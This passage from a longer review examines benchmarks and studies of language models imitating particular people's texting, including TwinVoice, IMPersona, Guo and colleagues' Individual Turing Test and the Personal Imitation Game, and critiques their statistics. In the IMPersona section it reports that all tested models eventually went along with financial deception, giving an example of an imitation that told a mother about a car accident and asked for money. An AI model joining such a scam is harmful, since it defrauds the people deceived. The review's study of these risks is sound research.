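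The biggest difference is between Telegram, where Claude Sonnet 4 scored 84.4%, and the microblog items, where it scored 53.9%. The wrong options in both data sets seem to come from people, so machine-written text can't explain this 30-point gap. The filter for unusual vocabulary and the different wording of the question may explain some of it. In a Telegram channel where some people write in Russian and others in English, a model could also sometimes find the right reply by its language alone. The writing prompt for Telegram includes a warning that the history and the new message may be in different languages.

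So the microblog result is probably the best guide to how well these models recognise an ordinary person from a short history. Claude scored 53.9% there, about twice the chance level but well below the 76.2% average.

### Which abilities are weakest

Du and colleagues also break the results down by the six capabilities. According to their results section, models are best at lexical fidelity and opinion consistency and worst at persona tone and memory recall. In the abstracts of both the 2025 and 2026 versions, however, they list the weak points as syntactic style and memory recall. In the conclusion of the 2025 version, they write that models are good at surface style but poor at memory recall and "opinion stability". The conclusion therefore contradicts the results on opinion, and memory recall is the only capability that is weak in every account.

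These statements are difficult to interpret partly because each bar in the chart behind them averages all three tests, two of which produce percentages and the third a score from 1 to 5. There is no neutral way to combine them. A rating of 2.13 becomes 43% if it is divided by five, but 28% if the lowest possible score counts as zero. The chart also has a line at 25% for chance level, which makes sense for the two tests with four options, but the rating has no chance level. A bar slightly above the line could therefore mean that a model did a little better than guessing on those two tests, or that it did no better than guessing and an ordinary rating raised its average.

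Averaging can also hide the difference between choosing and writing, which may vary by ability. For example, a model might be good at recognising sarcasm but bad at producing it. Du and colleagues also provide separate charts for each test and data set, which are more informative than the combined one. The captions on these charts refer to "all labeled capabilities", which suggests that they use the six true-or-false labels. That would keep generic replies like "haha yes" from lowering the memory results.

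The memory scores are low even though a model can often find the right option by style alone and GPT-5 concentrates on style when it matches replies, both of which should raise the scores. This suggests that memory recall really is weak. However, some of the low scores may come from replies that refer to things missing from the history, as the nickname in the LEGO example may do.

Du and colleagues also found that the models rank in nearly the same order on every capability, and concluded that stronger models improve fairly evenly across all six. The same pattern would appear if the six categories didn't measure separate abilities, as the overlapping labels suggest, because a model that is better at the task in general would do better in every category. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by removing one kind of information, for example by rewriting all four options in the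 same neutral style. If the categories work as intended, accuracy should then fall sharply on the style items but stay about the same on the memory and opinion items.

### Fifty items and three annotators

Du and colleagues had very little evidence for the claim in their 2025 abstract that models fall considerably short of humans, which they dropped the next year. They gave three expert annotators 50 of the microblog items in multiple-choice form. GPT-5 got 30 right (60%), the annotators averaged 64%, and the annotators' majority vote got 33 right (66%). The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5 runs from about 46% to 72%, which is too wide to establish whether it was worse or better than the annotators. They didn't compare models with humans on Telegram or fiction, or on writing replies.

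The 50 items may also have been easier than average. GPT-5 scored 46.9% on the full microblog set, 13 points lower than on the sample, so the humans' 64% isn't comparable with any model's score on all 2,000 items. Claude Sonnet 4 scored seven points higher than GPT-5 on the full set. If it had kept that lead on the sample, it would have matched the majority vote.

In this comparison, kappa among the annotators was 0.690, which means that a typical pair chose the same reply on about 38 of the 50 items, if the four options came up equally often. But each annotator was right on only about 32, so the pair must have chosen the same wrong reply on at least six. The same calculation for GPT-5 and an annotator also gives about six. On these items, somebody else's reply looked more like the user than the user's own reply did, both to people and to the model. More skill at reading the history might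 not help much here, because the history itself points to the wrong person. A friend of the user might do better than the annotators, who were strangers.

The check on GPT-5 as a judge has similar limits. For the matching task, kappa was 0.646 between GPT-5 and the humans and 0.673 among the humans, but these figures also come from only 50 items. For the 1-to-5 rating, Du and colleagues used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two raters rank the replies in the same order and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. It was 0.591 between GPT-5 and the annotators and 0.605 among the annotators. GPT-5 therefore agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, but that agreement was only moderate.

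Spearman's correlation doesn't measure how generous the raters are. If GPT-5 had scored every reply one point lower than a human would, the correlation would be the same. The correlation therefore gives some support for comparing models, but not for calling 2.13 a low score by human standards. The annotators' instructions also describe all the material as Chinese, so the check seems to have covered only the microblog items. The fiction items, which use a different matching prompt, apparently had no human check.

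### Newer models

*Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, from May 2026, reports scores for newer models, but only on the multiple-choice test. GPT-5.4 scored 64%, which is hard to compare with GPT-5's 71.2%. The GPT-5 figure is Du and colleagues' average, which gives the three data sets equal weight. If every item counted equally, GPT-5 would have about 69%. The 2026 paper describes the whole benchmark as its test set, but the experiments used samples of 100 items for many of the larger tasks. This task was probably one of them, since all the TwinVoice scores are whole percentages. With 100 items, the confidence interval for GPT-5.4 runs from about 54% to 73%.

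The small GPT-5-nano scored 23%, no better than guessing. Another small model, which its developers had trained to play characters from novels, scored 7%. That is well below guessing, so the model probably often failed to give a valid answer. Low scores on such a test can reflect trouble with the answer format as well as trouble imitating the person.

An open model with 8 billion parameters improved from 43% to 61% after a kind of reinforcement learning in which a judge model criticised each attempt in words and the model tried again with the criticism in its prompt. With ordinary reinforcement learning, where the judge gives only a number, the same model reached 47%. Both versions trained on data that included 1,024 multiple-choice items based on Bluesky posts, novels from Project Gutenberg and messages from the same Telegram crawl that TwinVoice uses, so some of the improvement may come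 from familiarity with the format and the material. The trained model was not asked to write any TwinVoice replies, and the 2025 ratings suggest that a model that chooses better won't necessarily write more like the person.

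## IMPersona: three-minute chats with people who know the target

TwinVoice can score a reply by comparing it with the real one. That isn't possible in a live chat, because once Dee can ask a follow-up question, nobody knows what Callum would have written. IMPersona, published in April 2025 by Shi and colleagues at Princeton University, used human judges instead. People who knew a target person chatted with either that person or a model imitating them, then judged whether their partner was a human or an AI. The best model was judged human in 44% of its chats, and the real people in 71% of theirs.

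Shi and colleagues worried that a scammer could use such a model to defraud somebody's friends or parents by writing to them. All the models they tested eventually went along with financial deception. In one example, an imitation running on Claude told a mother about a car accident and asked her to help with the medical bills.

### The set-up

Twelve people supplied histories from iMessage and Facebook Messenger, some going back to 2015. The 114 judges who knew a target ranged from close family to slight acquaintances, and most were computer science students in their early twenties. The results table lists 1,018 chats, or about nine per judge. The true number is probably a little higher, because one model's pass rate of 12.50% is impossible with the 90 chats listed for it but would fit 12 passes in 96 chats.

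Each chat started from a conversation prompt and lasted three minutes. The partners took turns and could send several messages in one turn. The judge then guessed "human" or "AI", rated the partner from 1 (definitely AI) to 7 (definitely human) and gave a reason. The *pass rate* is the share of chats in which the judge guessed "human". After every chat, judges learned whether their guess was right. This could have taught them to spot the models, but their accuracy didn't change significantly from round to round.

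A model that answers instantly is easy to identify, so the researchers delayed its replies to match the target person's typing speed and added random pauses. They also ordered the chats so that every system appeared equally often in each position. They asked the judges to chat naturally but didn't stop them from trying to trick their chat partners.

To protect their private information, the people being imitated could control what their imitations sent. This was sensible, but it may have biased the results, because they could also hold back replies that seemed too silly.

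Shi and colleagues collected just over 6,500 messages, which is six or seven per chat from both sides together. A judge therefore typically had only three or four messages from the other side to base a decision on.

### Cereal, aliens and family traditions

The researchers wrote 120 conversation prompts of two kinds, to test style separately from personal knowledge. The *stylistic* prompts are on general topics, such as pineapple on pizza, whether cereal is a soup, why we haven't heard from aliens, and how mugs would work if gravity pulled sideways. The *contextual* prompts are about the person's own life, such as a favourite comfort meal, odd family traditions or the reasons for changing degree. A model that does well on the stylistic prompts but badly on the contextual ones has presumably learned how the person writes but not the facts of their life.

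The two kinds still overlap. Callum might argue that cereal is a soup because he eats it for dinner after a night shift, and Dee will rate a correct description of his favourite meal poorly if it reads like a restaurant review.

### The models and their memory

All the models date from 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet were prompted without fine-tuning. Each received a sample of the target person's chat and had access to a memory of that person's life. The other systems were versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller open model from Meta, which Shi and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA on 500 examples, 4,000 examples or nearly all those available (about 13,000 per person on average). The person's replies in these examples average about 20 tokens, so the smallest training set contained only about 10,700 tokens of replies.

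The layered memory mentioned earlier has three tiers. For Callum, they might contain:

1. short, dated memories of single conversations, such as "complained about working nights until Sunday"
2. broader memories, such as "has worked a run of nights every month since spring"
3. generalisations, such as "hospital shift work, 2022 to 2026"

When Dee asks about the ferry, the memory manager, the model that searches the memory, first checks whether the memories it fetched earlier in the chat are enough. If they aren't, it picks the relevant generalisations from its list and opens the more detailed memories they came from. It can also search for similar memories on the same tier. It collects up to seven memories, then writes a short summary with names and dates for the model playing Callum. If the memories don't answer the question, it outputs "NO" and can search again. Shi and colleagues fixed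 this routine because a less constrained manager sometimes searched for too long.

The design could solve the problem in the ferry example, where ordinary retrieval may miss the messages about night shifts. If the manager's list includes "hospital shift work", it can infer that whether Callum can accept a Saturday invitation depends on his shifts. For comparison, the researchers also tested an ordinary search, which fetched the seven lowest-tier memories closest to the last four messages.

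### Which differences are real

The number after each ± is the *standard error*, a measure of how much a result would typically vary if the researchers repeated the test with new chats.

| System | Pass rate | Rating, all prompts | Rating, contextual | Rating, stylistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, three-tier memory | 5.41% ± 2.15 | 2.08 ± 0.14 | 1.82 ± 0.21 | 2.33 ± 0.24 |
| o1, three-tier memory | 12.50% ± 3.38 | 2.12 ± 0.15 | 2.41 ± 0.26 | 1.77 ± 0.09 |
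| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three-tier memory | 25.00% ± 3.95 | 2.90 ± 0.15 | 3.06 ± 0.27 | 2.79 ± 0.16 |
| Llama, 500 examples, three-tier memory | 25.43% ± 4.48 | 2.97 ± 0.22 | 2.53 ± 0.27 | 3.08 ± 0.34 |
| Llama, 4,000 examples, three-tier memory | 35.14% ± 4.53 | 3.43 ± 0.18 | 4.11 ± 0.26 | 2.81 ± 0.23 |
| Llama, all examples, no memory | 42.11% ± 4.62 | 3.50 ± 0.14 | 3.50 ± 0.28 | 3.48 ± 0.17 |
| Llama, all examples, ordinary search | 40.81% ± 6.79 | 3.47 ± 0.35 | 3.94 ± 0.55 | 2.97 ± 0.58 |
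| Llama, all examples, three-tier memory | 44.44% ± 4.78 | 3.75 ± 0.20 | 4.17 ± 0.29 | 3.19 ± 0.27 |
| The real people | 70.53% ± 2.70 | 4.77 ± 0.11 | 5.05 ± 0.16 | 4.39 ± 0.15 |

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a simple way to test a difference between two such scores. The standard error of the difference is

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²)

and a difference of more than 1.96 times this amount is significant at the usual 5% level. For the real people and the best model, the difference is 26.1 points and its standard error is √(2.70² + 4.78²), or 5.5 points. The difference is therefore 4.8 standard errors, far more than chance would explain. The same calculation for other pairs gives mixed results:

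| Comparison of pass rates | Difference in points | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people over the best model | 26.1 | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| Best model over Claude | 19.4 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| All examples over 500, both with three-tier memory | 19.0 | 6.6 | 2.9 |
| All examples over 4,000, both with three-tier memory | 9.3 | 6.6 | 1.4 |
| Three-tier memory over no memory | 2.3 | 6.7 | 0.4 |
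| 500 examples over Claude | 0.4 | 6.0 | 0.1 |

A small model trained on all of a person's messages beat much larger models that only had a prompt. The memory may have helped or hurt its chances of passing, since the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 15.

The memory looks more useful on the contextual prompts, where the average rating rose from 3.50 to 4.17. This gain is only 1.7 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive, though Shi and colleagues describe the benefits as clear. On the stylistic prompts the rating fell from 3.48 to 3.19, which they attribute to models forcing irrelevant remembered details into conversations. That is plausible, since it would be odd for Callum to mention a 2023 boat trip while discussing cereal, but a fall of this size could easily be due to chance.

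These ratios may also be too high. The printed standard errors fit the formula for independent chats, but each judge had several chats, and all the imitations were of the same twelve people. One suspicious judge could lower several scores at once. Miller recommends correcting for this kind of clustering, and on three ordinary benchmarks the corrected standard errors were between 1.1 and 3 times as large. If they doubled here, the real people would still be clearly ahead of the best model, but the best model's lead over Claude would no longer be significant. However, when the same judges rate two systems, their general level of suspicion partly cancels out in the comparison, and accounting for that would raise the ratios.

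### How much data an imitation needs

Shi and colleagues emphasise how little data an imitation needs. They state that models trained on 500 examples could exceed the best prompted models, but the two score almost the same in the table, at 25.43% and 25.00%. It is still notable that an 8-billion-parameter model could match Claude 3.5 Sonnet after so little training. But the 500-example model also had the three-tier memory, so it probably drew on many more than 500 of the person's messages.

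With the memory in place, more data raised the average rating from 2.97 with 500 examples to 3.43 with 4,000 and 3.75 with all of them. Shi and colleagues describe the relationship as a power law, in which each doubling of the data multiplies the rating by about the same factor. Their data can't establish the exact shape, since some targets had only 20 chats with two judges.

Between 500 and 4,000 examples, the rating on contextual prompts rose from 2.53 to 4.11, a difference of more than four standard errors, while the rating on stylistic prompts didn't improve (3.08 and 2.81). This is surprising because fine-tuning is supposed to teach style while the memory supplies facts, and Guo and colleagues later found roughly this division. Both models had the same kind of memory. The additional messages may have taught the model facts about the person, or the better-trained model may have used the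 facts it was given more naturally. In either case, the contextual rating doesn't measure the memory alone.

The ratings of the real people show another problem with the split. They scored 5.05 on contextual prompts and only 4.39 on stylistic ones, even though they knew themselves equally well in both cases, because contextual prompts give a real person more chances to prove who they are. A model with equal ratings on both kinds, such as Llama without memory, is therefore further behind the real people on contextual prompts than on stylistic ones.

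### Close friends who never text

Before the test, judges reported how close they were to the target person, how often the two texted and how much they had used AI. Only texting frequency and AI experience significantly predicted how well they could tell the models from the person. Siblings and friends who rarely texted the target often struggled.

This makes sense because the test consists of text messages. Callum's sister may see him every Sunday and know his opinions well, but if they never text, she won't know that he types in lower case. Someone who texts him every week to swap shifts may do better. The pass rate therefore depends on how the judges know the target, and a different group of acquaintances could have produced a noticeably different figure. The choice of model still mattered more than anything about the judge.

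### What gave the models away

The prompted models were too enthusiastic and too polished. In one chat about fake excuses for missing a party, Claude used abbreviations and emoji like the target's, but the judge gave it a 2 because the target would never have sounded so excited. When asked whether college was worth it, o1 wrote several paragraphs of balanced reflection, including an "occasional grimace at my bank statements", and also got a 2.

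The prompt may have been part of the problem. It gave the models a sample chat and told them to reply in the person's style, without describing that style. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, told GPT-4 to be very concise, use slang and make occasional spelling mistakes. Strangers took it for a human 54% of the time, compared with 22% for ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. GPT-4o scored only 5% in IMPersona. The judges and the task were different, but a score that low suggests that its messages didn't sound like anybody's texts, let alone the target's. In UC San Diego's tests, GPT-4.5 passed twice as often when its prompt gave it a character, which suggests that a better prompt could also raise Claude's 25%.

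The fine-tuned models sounded more natural but abruptly changed the subject or their opinion. Shi and colleagues think they learned this from the training data, because real messages often react to things outside the chat. If the fire alarm goes off while Callum is discussing the weekend with Dee, his next message will be about the alarm. A model trained only on the text may learn to switch topics for no reason.

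Judges were most successful when they asked about something current or local. In a chat about watching football, for example, a question about the recent Super Bowl halftime show would expose the model. Asking where the partner was, or what it was like there, also worked. The models stayed in character when asked "Are you AI?", and attempts to trick them into ignoring their instructions didn't work reliably.

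Much of the models' lack of current knowledge came from the set-up of IMPersona, which gave them the date but no news, though Shi and colleagues regard it as a fundamental weakness of language models. Jannai, Meron and colleagues (2023), in *Human or Not?*, the online game on which IMPersona is based, had already put the local time, weather and headlines into their bots' prompts. This didn't remove the weakness completely, since players spotted the bots in 68% of games where the conversation turned to geopolitical conflicts, compared with 60% of games overall. Headlines also wouldn't include personal facts such as whether Callum is on the bus. Still, a model with a news feed would probably have had a higher pass rate in IMPersona without being any better at imitating the target person.

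### "Human or AI?" is a different question from "Is this Callum?"

Judges knew that their partner was either their friend or a machine. If Dee notices careful punctuation, she should answer "AI", because her friend Callum doesn't write like that. Her knowledge of him therefore helps her catch a bad imitation. But she can also answer "human" just because the messages read like any young person's texts and don't contradict anything she remembers.

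Two of the published chats suggest that this happened. In one, Llama without memory wrote that it had bought a 4K camera and taken up photography for a while. The judge couldn't remember the person being interested in photography, but still answered "human", with a rating of 6. Checking the chat against the person's actual history would probably have shown that the camera was an error. In the other, Llama with memory contradicted itself, writing that it had skipped an insane number of classes, then that it hadn't skipped any. It still got a 7, partly for its attitude to humanities classes.

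Friends and relatives mistook the real people for machines about three times in ten. Real people are misjudged at very similar rates in ordinary Turing tests, where the judges are strangers. They were judged human 67% of the time in Jones and Bergen's five-minute chats and 73% of the time in the two-minute chats of Jannai and colleagues. Knowing the person doesn't seem to have made judges much better at recognising them, at least in three minutes.

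Jones and Bergen suggest that people become more likely to mistake humans for machines as their opinion of AI improves. The mix of partners in IMPersona may have added to this effect. Only 285 of the 1,018 listed chats were with the real person, so judges who learned after each chat whether their partner was human could see that most of their partners were machines.

Fifty percent is a poor target here because suspicious judges also reject real people, although Jones and Bergen defend it for the ordinary test as the point where judges do no better than chance at spotting a machine. The best imitation fell less than 6 points short of 50%, but 26 points short of the real people. If half of a judge's partners had been the real friend and half the best model, guesses at these rates would have been right 63% of the time, which is not much better than chance for someone who knows the person.

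The pass rate doesn't show how much of the model's success came from resembling the target. Shi and colleagues could have tested this by training a model on somebody else's messages and having it pose as Callum. If it had also passed about 40% of the time, the training would mostly have taught Llama to text like a human. Later researchers addressed the problem by changing the judges or opponents. Guo and colleagues showed the same replies to friends and strangers, while Wellyanto and colleagues put the real person and an impersonator in the same chat and made the judge choose between them.

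## The Individual Turing Test: friends and strangers rank the same replies

In March 2026, Guo and colleagues published a case study that comes closer than IMPersona to testing whether a model texts like the target person, rather than just like a human. They showed the same real reply and five simulated ones to the target person's friends and to strangers. The friends ranked the real reply first more often than any imitation, while the strangers often preferred an imitation.

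### One volunteer, sixty questions

A volunteer contributed about ten years of private messages, 72,652 of them in 12,151 conversations. The researchers merged messages that one person had sent within two minutes, and used a five-minute window to pair messages with replies. They also removed repetitive messages with little information, such as acknowledgements. These steps probably make the data easier to learn from, but they change the record. If Callum reads Dee's message at the start of a shift and answers at the end, the five-minute window may exclude the exchange, and the filter would probably remove his "haha yes".

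The test used 30 everyday questions, such as "What news did you see recently?", and 30 opinion questions, such as whether the volunteer cares more about facts or opinions when reading news. These read more like interview questions than texts from a friend, so they rarely call for an answer that mentions a shared past, as Callum's "BOATS" does.

Seven friends and five strangers acted as judges. The friends had all known the volunteer for at least three years, and none were close relatives. The strangers received a basic profile of the volunteer covering work experience, education and demographics. Judges saw the six replies in random order and ranked them by how plausibly they came from the volunteer.

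All five imitations ran on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned one version with LoRA, added retrieval to another, and added A-Mem to a third. A-Mem is a memory system in which a model turns past exchanges into notes and links related ones. The fourth version combined fine-tuning with retrieval, and the fifth combined it with A-Mem.

### Counting first places

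The main measure is the *selection rate*, the share of all first places that a system m receives:

SR(m) = first places for m / first places for all six replies

Suppose Callum's seven friends each rank six replies to each of two messages, giving 14 first-place votes. His real replies get five, A-Mem with fine-tuning gets four, retrieval with fine-tuning gets three, and fine-tuning alone gets two. The real replies have the highest selection rate at 5/14, or 36%, about twice the chance level of 17%, but the friends choose an imitation 64% of the time.

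The rate also depends on which other systems are in the test. If the retrieval and fine-tuning version had been left out, its three first places might all have gone to the similar A-Mem version, which would then have beaten the real replies by seven first places to five. Pairwise comparisons avoid this problem by counting how often judges rank one reply above another, regardless of where they rank the other four. The chance level is 50%.

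### Friends and strangers disagree

The friends selected the real reply at the highest rate. It also beat the best imitation, A-Mem with fine-tuning, in a pairwise comparison (p = 0.006). Guo and colleagues don't report the win rate, but the p-value allows an estimate. If all seven friends ranked all 60 sets of replies, there were 420 comparisons, and the real reply won about 56% of them. The p-values for other pairs of systems are consistent with only about 240 to 300 comparisons, perhaps because of ties or missing rankings. That many comparisons would put the win rate at 57% or 58%.

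People who had known the volunteer for years therefore preferred the real reply to the best imitation only slightly more than half the time. Guo and colleagues conclude that all the models remain "substantially below human performance", which seems too strong for the model that produced the best imitation.

The strangers preferred A-Mem without fine-tuning to the real reply, with a p-value of about 0.00000005. With five strangers and 60 questions, there were at most 300 comparisons, so A-Mem's reply must have won at least 65% of them. But the friends put this system in the bottom group.

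Guo and colleagues call the strangers' version the General Turing Test and treat it as a measure of how human the replies seem. But the strangers, like the friends, judged how plausibly each reply came from the volunteer. They also had a profile of the volunteer, so a reply could do well by sounding like someone with that job and education. The result is good evidence that strangers are poor judges of whether an imitation resembles someone, but weaker evidence that the replies would pass for human, because nobody asked the judges to identify the machine-written replies.

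An earlier experiment with a similar design also found that people familiar with the target are better at identifying the real reply. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), participants tried to pick Daniel Dennett's real answer from a set of five. A version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on his works wrote the other four. Experts on Dennett picked correctly 51% of the time, compared with the 80% the researchers had predicted, while ordinary participants were close to the chance level of 20%.

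### What fine-tuning and memory each contribute

The friends ranked replies from retrieval with fine-tuning above those from retrieval alone in 69.4% of comparisons, and above those from fine-tuning alone in 61.4%. They ranked fine-tuning alone above retrieval alone in 60.8%.

Guo and colleagues explain this as a division of labour. Fine-tuning teaches the model the volunteer's tone, brevity and informal phrasing, which matter most in everyday chat. Retrieval and A-Mem supply past statements, which keep the model's opinions consistent with the volunteer's. One of their examples is a question about whether the volunteer is more drawn to the opportunities of big cities or the slower pace of smaller ones. The volunteer chose big cities, because you meet all kinds of people there. The imitations answered as follows (a lower average rank is better):

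| System | Reply | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| A-Mem and fine-tuning | Finds small cities too slow and would rather work elsewhere | 2.33 |
| Retrieval and fine-tuning | "Probably the opportunities. Big cities just offer more possibilities." | 3.17 |
| Fine-tuning only | "Ah, that's a tough one." Finds both appealing and asks the question back | 3.33 |
| Retrieval only | Envies the opportunities, mentions the competition and asks two questions back | 3.50 |
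| A-Mem only | Leans towards big cities but sometimes wants the quiet of a small town | 3.67 |

The model with only fine-tuning sounds casual but dodges the question. The two without fine-tuning lean toward the volunteer's opinion but hedge like an assistant. The best imitation is blunt and agrees with the volunteer, though for a different reason. These replies fit the explanation, except that the judges ranked the reply with no opinion slightly above two that had roughly the right one.

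The general evidence that memory matters more for opinions is weaker. Guo and colleagues counted first places separately for the two types of question, but they reported significance tests only for both types combined. Fine-tuning alone beat retrieval alone in 60.8% of comparisons overall. If half of these concerned opinions, retrieval could have won most of that half only if fine-tuning won more than 71% of the everyday comparisons. That is possible, but it would be a very large difference between the two types.

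Guo and colleagues also cite word overlap with the real replies as a sign that retrieval and memory ground the imitations in the volunteer's history. *Recall*, the share of the real reply's words that appear in the imitation, was 0.29 for retrieval alone and 0.36 for A-Mem alone, compared with 0.21 for fine-tuning alone.

Length is a likelier explanation. Both measures count the same shared words, but precision divides them by the length of the imitation and recall by the length of the real reply. Therefore,

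recall / precision ≈ length of the imitation / length of the real reply

By this rough calculation, the replies from retrieval alone and A-Mem alone were about three times as long as the volunteer's, so they had more chances to include the right words. The two combined systems, which also used retrieval or A-Mem, wrote replies of about the right length and had the lowest recall of the five.

Length might also explain some of the friends' preferences, because friends know how long the volunteer's messages usually are and strangers don't. Judges can be very sensitive to length. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026), three people rated the emojis that eight models had chosen to summarise sentences. The average number of emojis accounted for 79% of the variation between the models' scores, and the models' ranking changed when Sadab and Sakhawat compared only outputs of equal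 length. Guo and colleagues could check for this by comparing only replies of similar length.

Fine-tuning's advantage may also depend on having so many messages. Salemi and Zamani (2024), in *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, got nearly the opposite result on seven tasks such as tagging films and writing headlines. Retrieval improved performance by 14.92% on average, LoRA by 1.07%, and both together by 15.98%. Fine-tuning helped more when there was more data about a user, and most on email subject lines, the task with private data. Ten years of private messages are therefore close to ideal for fine-tuning. Imitating the volunteer's texts also depends much more on tone than tagging films does.

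### How far back the history should go

Guo and colleagues tested whether older messages help, using their strongest system, A-Mem with fine-tuning. They started with only the most recent year and added earlier years one at a time. Word overlap with the real replies rose until the history covered about eight years, then levelled off and fell slightly. They suggest that the oldest messages contain outdated habits that dilute the more recent ones.

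This is plausible, because people's writing changes. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026) reports that writers become harder to identify as the gap between training and test texts grows, apparently because they move to a new, equally complex style. In *When Writing Style Drifts* (2026), authorship software was already much less accurate when the two texts were a year apart.

Surprisingly, messages from seven or eight years ago still helped, probably because each added year also brought more messages. A larger history is more likely to contain something relevant to a question, and some facts stay true for a long time. Callum's vow about boats is still useful after six years, even if he has stopped using the slang he wrote it in. To separate the effect of age from that of quantity, testers would have to compare equal numbers of old and recent messages.

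The friends did not judge any of these replies, and word overlap can't show whether the older messages made the imitation more convincing to them or led it to repeat opinions the volunteer no longer held. The eight-year figure is therefore a rough finding about one person's archive and a poor basis for deciding how much of someone else's history to use.

### Seven friends are not hundreds of judges

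The reported p-values come from binomial tests, which, like IMPersona's standard errors, ignore the fact that each judge made many judgements.

*How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (Steen and Markert, 2021) measured how much this can matter by simulating ratings of equally good summarisation systems. When the same three judges rated summaries of all 100 documents, standard tests found a significant difference in about 40% of trials, instead of the intended 5%. In Sadab and Sakhawat's real emoji ratings, 19 of the 28 differences between models were significant under a conventional analysis, but none were when they treated each judge as one unit. They calculated that three judges could not produce a reliable ranking, however many sentences they rated.

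Guo and colleagues had more judges than that, but only seven friends. The table shows how their p-values would change if the true standard errors were twice what the tests assume, which is within the range Miller found on ordinary benchmarks. The first and last win rates are the estimates from above.

| Comparison | Judges | Win rate | Reported p | p with doubled standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
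| Real reply over A-Mem and fine-tuning | Friends | 56–58% | 0.006 | 0.11 |
| Retrieval and fine-tuning over retrieval only | Friends | 69.4% | 0.00000000003 | 0.0005 |
| Retrieval and fine-tuning over fine-tuning only | Friends | 61.4% | 0.00006 | 0.03 |
| Fine-tuning only over retrieval only | Friends | 60.8% | 0.0006 | 0.05 |
| A-Mem only over real reply | Strangers | at least 65% | 0.00000005 | 0.004 |

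The benefit of adding fine-tuning to retrieval and the strangers' preference for an imitation would easily remain significant, but the friends' preference for the real reply over the best imitation would not. A cautious alternative is to count each friend once, by which of two replies they ranked higher more often. All seven would then have to agree for a significant result, since six out of seven gives a p-value of 0.06. Guo and colleagues don't report results for individual friends.

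The test had only one target person, so it can't be used to estimate how much the results would vary from person to person, and better statistics wouldn't fix that. Someone with a very distinctive way of texting might be easier for a model to copy, but friends might also notice mistakes more quickly.

The model was also small, and by late 2026 it was old. A stronger model might use retrieved messages without hedging or writing three times too much, which would reduce the advantage of fine-tuning. But in IMPersona, a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a larger model doesn't always make up for not being trained on the person's messages. Guo and colleagues didn't test a large model with retrieval, although this is probably the easiest way for most people to build an imitation today.

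## The Personal Imitation Game: a model against the person's own friends

Wellyanto and colleagues, at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, gave a large model access to about ten years of one man's messages and had it pose as him in live chats with his friends. In 7 of 10 rounds, the friends chose the model over another friend who was pretending to be him. When he took part in the chat, they chose him over the model in 13 of 20 rounds. Guessing could easily have produced either result, so the study's method and what the friends noticed are more useful than its scores.

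### The rules

Three players who know one another share a chat room. One is the interrogator, one is the target person, and one is an impersonator. The software hides the names of the last two behind the aliases X and Y, and the interrogator has up to ten minutes to work out which is the target. As interrogator, Dee has to decide whether X or Y is Callum, whereas in IMPersona she would have to decide whether her partner was a human or a machine. An impersonator who merely sounds human will therefore lose to a player who sounds more like Callum.

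Dee could end the game at once by asking what she gave Callum for his birthday. To prevent this, the researchers set a topic for each round: getting a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, stopping a runaway train, or defusing a bomb in a museum. In the games between humans, a correct guess earned the interrogator and the target $5 each, and a wrong one earned the impersonator $10. Players who asked personal questions unrelated to the topic forfeited the round's prize.

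These topics, such as an elephant rescue, are unlikely to bring up personal details like Callum's views on boats, so the game mostly tests whether an impersonator can imitate how he writes and how he tackles a problem with friends. The shared room also makes imitation easier, because the impersonator can read the real Callum's messages and copy habits such as dropping apostrophes.

### How well friends recognise each other

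In the 30 rounds with human players only, interrogators identified the right friend just 17 times, even though they saw about 23 messages per round from the target and 20 from the impersonator. IMPersona's judges typically saw only three or four messages from their partner.

The interrogators were also far too confident. After each guess, they used a slider to estimate the probability that they had picked the right player. Their average estimate was 80%, but they were right only 57% of the time. Those who guessed correctly were somewhat more confident (86%) than those who didn't (72%).

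A close friend may be better both at spotting an impostor and at being one. The three closest groups had the most extreme results: interrogators were wrong in all three rounds in one group and right in every round in the other two. Wellyanto and colleagues treat this as an untested pattern. If every round had a 57% chance of success, two or three of the ten groups would get all their rounds right or all wrong by luck. Three such groups would be exactly the three closest about once in 120 times by chance. But many patterns like this could turn up in a small data set, so this one may still be luck.

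In interviews after the games, players described three kinds of cue:

| Kind of cue | What it covers | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Writing style | Word choice, sentence structure, typos, emojis, reply speed | A player whose own style is "a little more formal with no shorthands" |
| Personality | The "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness, neuroticism | A friend who will "try to have a funny reply to everything" |
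| Biography | Age and background, personal history, values and preferences | A biology student who used words from the subject |

The researchers divided these into twelve narrower cues, but most groups relied on only four: word choice, small habits such as typos and emojis, conscientiousness and extraversion. Players rarely mentioned values, preferences or demographic details. The topics may have caused this, since a plan to stop a train shows whether someone is organised but not how they vote.

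The interviews show which cues people think they use. The researchers didn't check whether players who relied on a particular cue guessed correctly more often. Some of the cues may have been misleading, since the success rate was so close to chance.

### Building the impersonator

The paper's lead author served as the target person. He collected 434,085 messages from Facebook Messenger, iMessage, Instagram, WhatsApp and two dating apps, dating from 2013 to 2024. He had sent 39% of them himself. The model was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, without fine-tuning. Before each reply, the system retrieved passages from this archive and added them to the prompt, along with three documents about the author:

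- **A personality profile.** He took a 120-question test of the Big Five traits, and the researchers turned the scores into phrases such as "a bit cheerful".
- **A style profile.** This listed his distinctive words, sentence habits and spellings.
- **An autobiography.** He wrote 2,400 words about his life and values in an hour.

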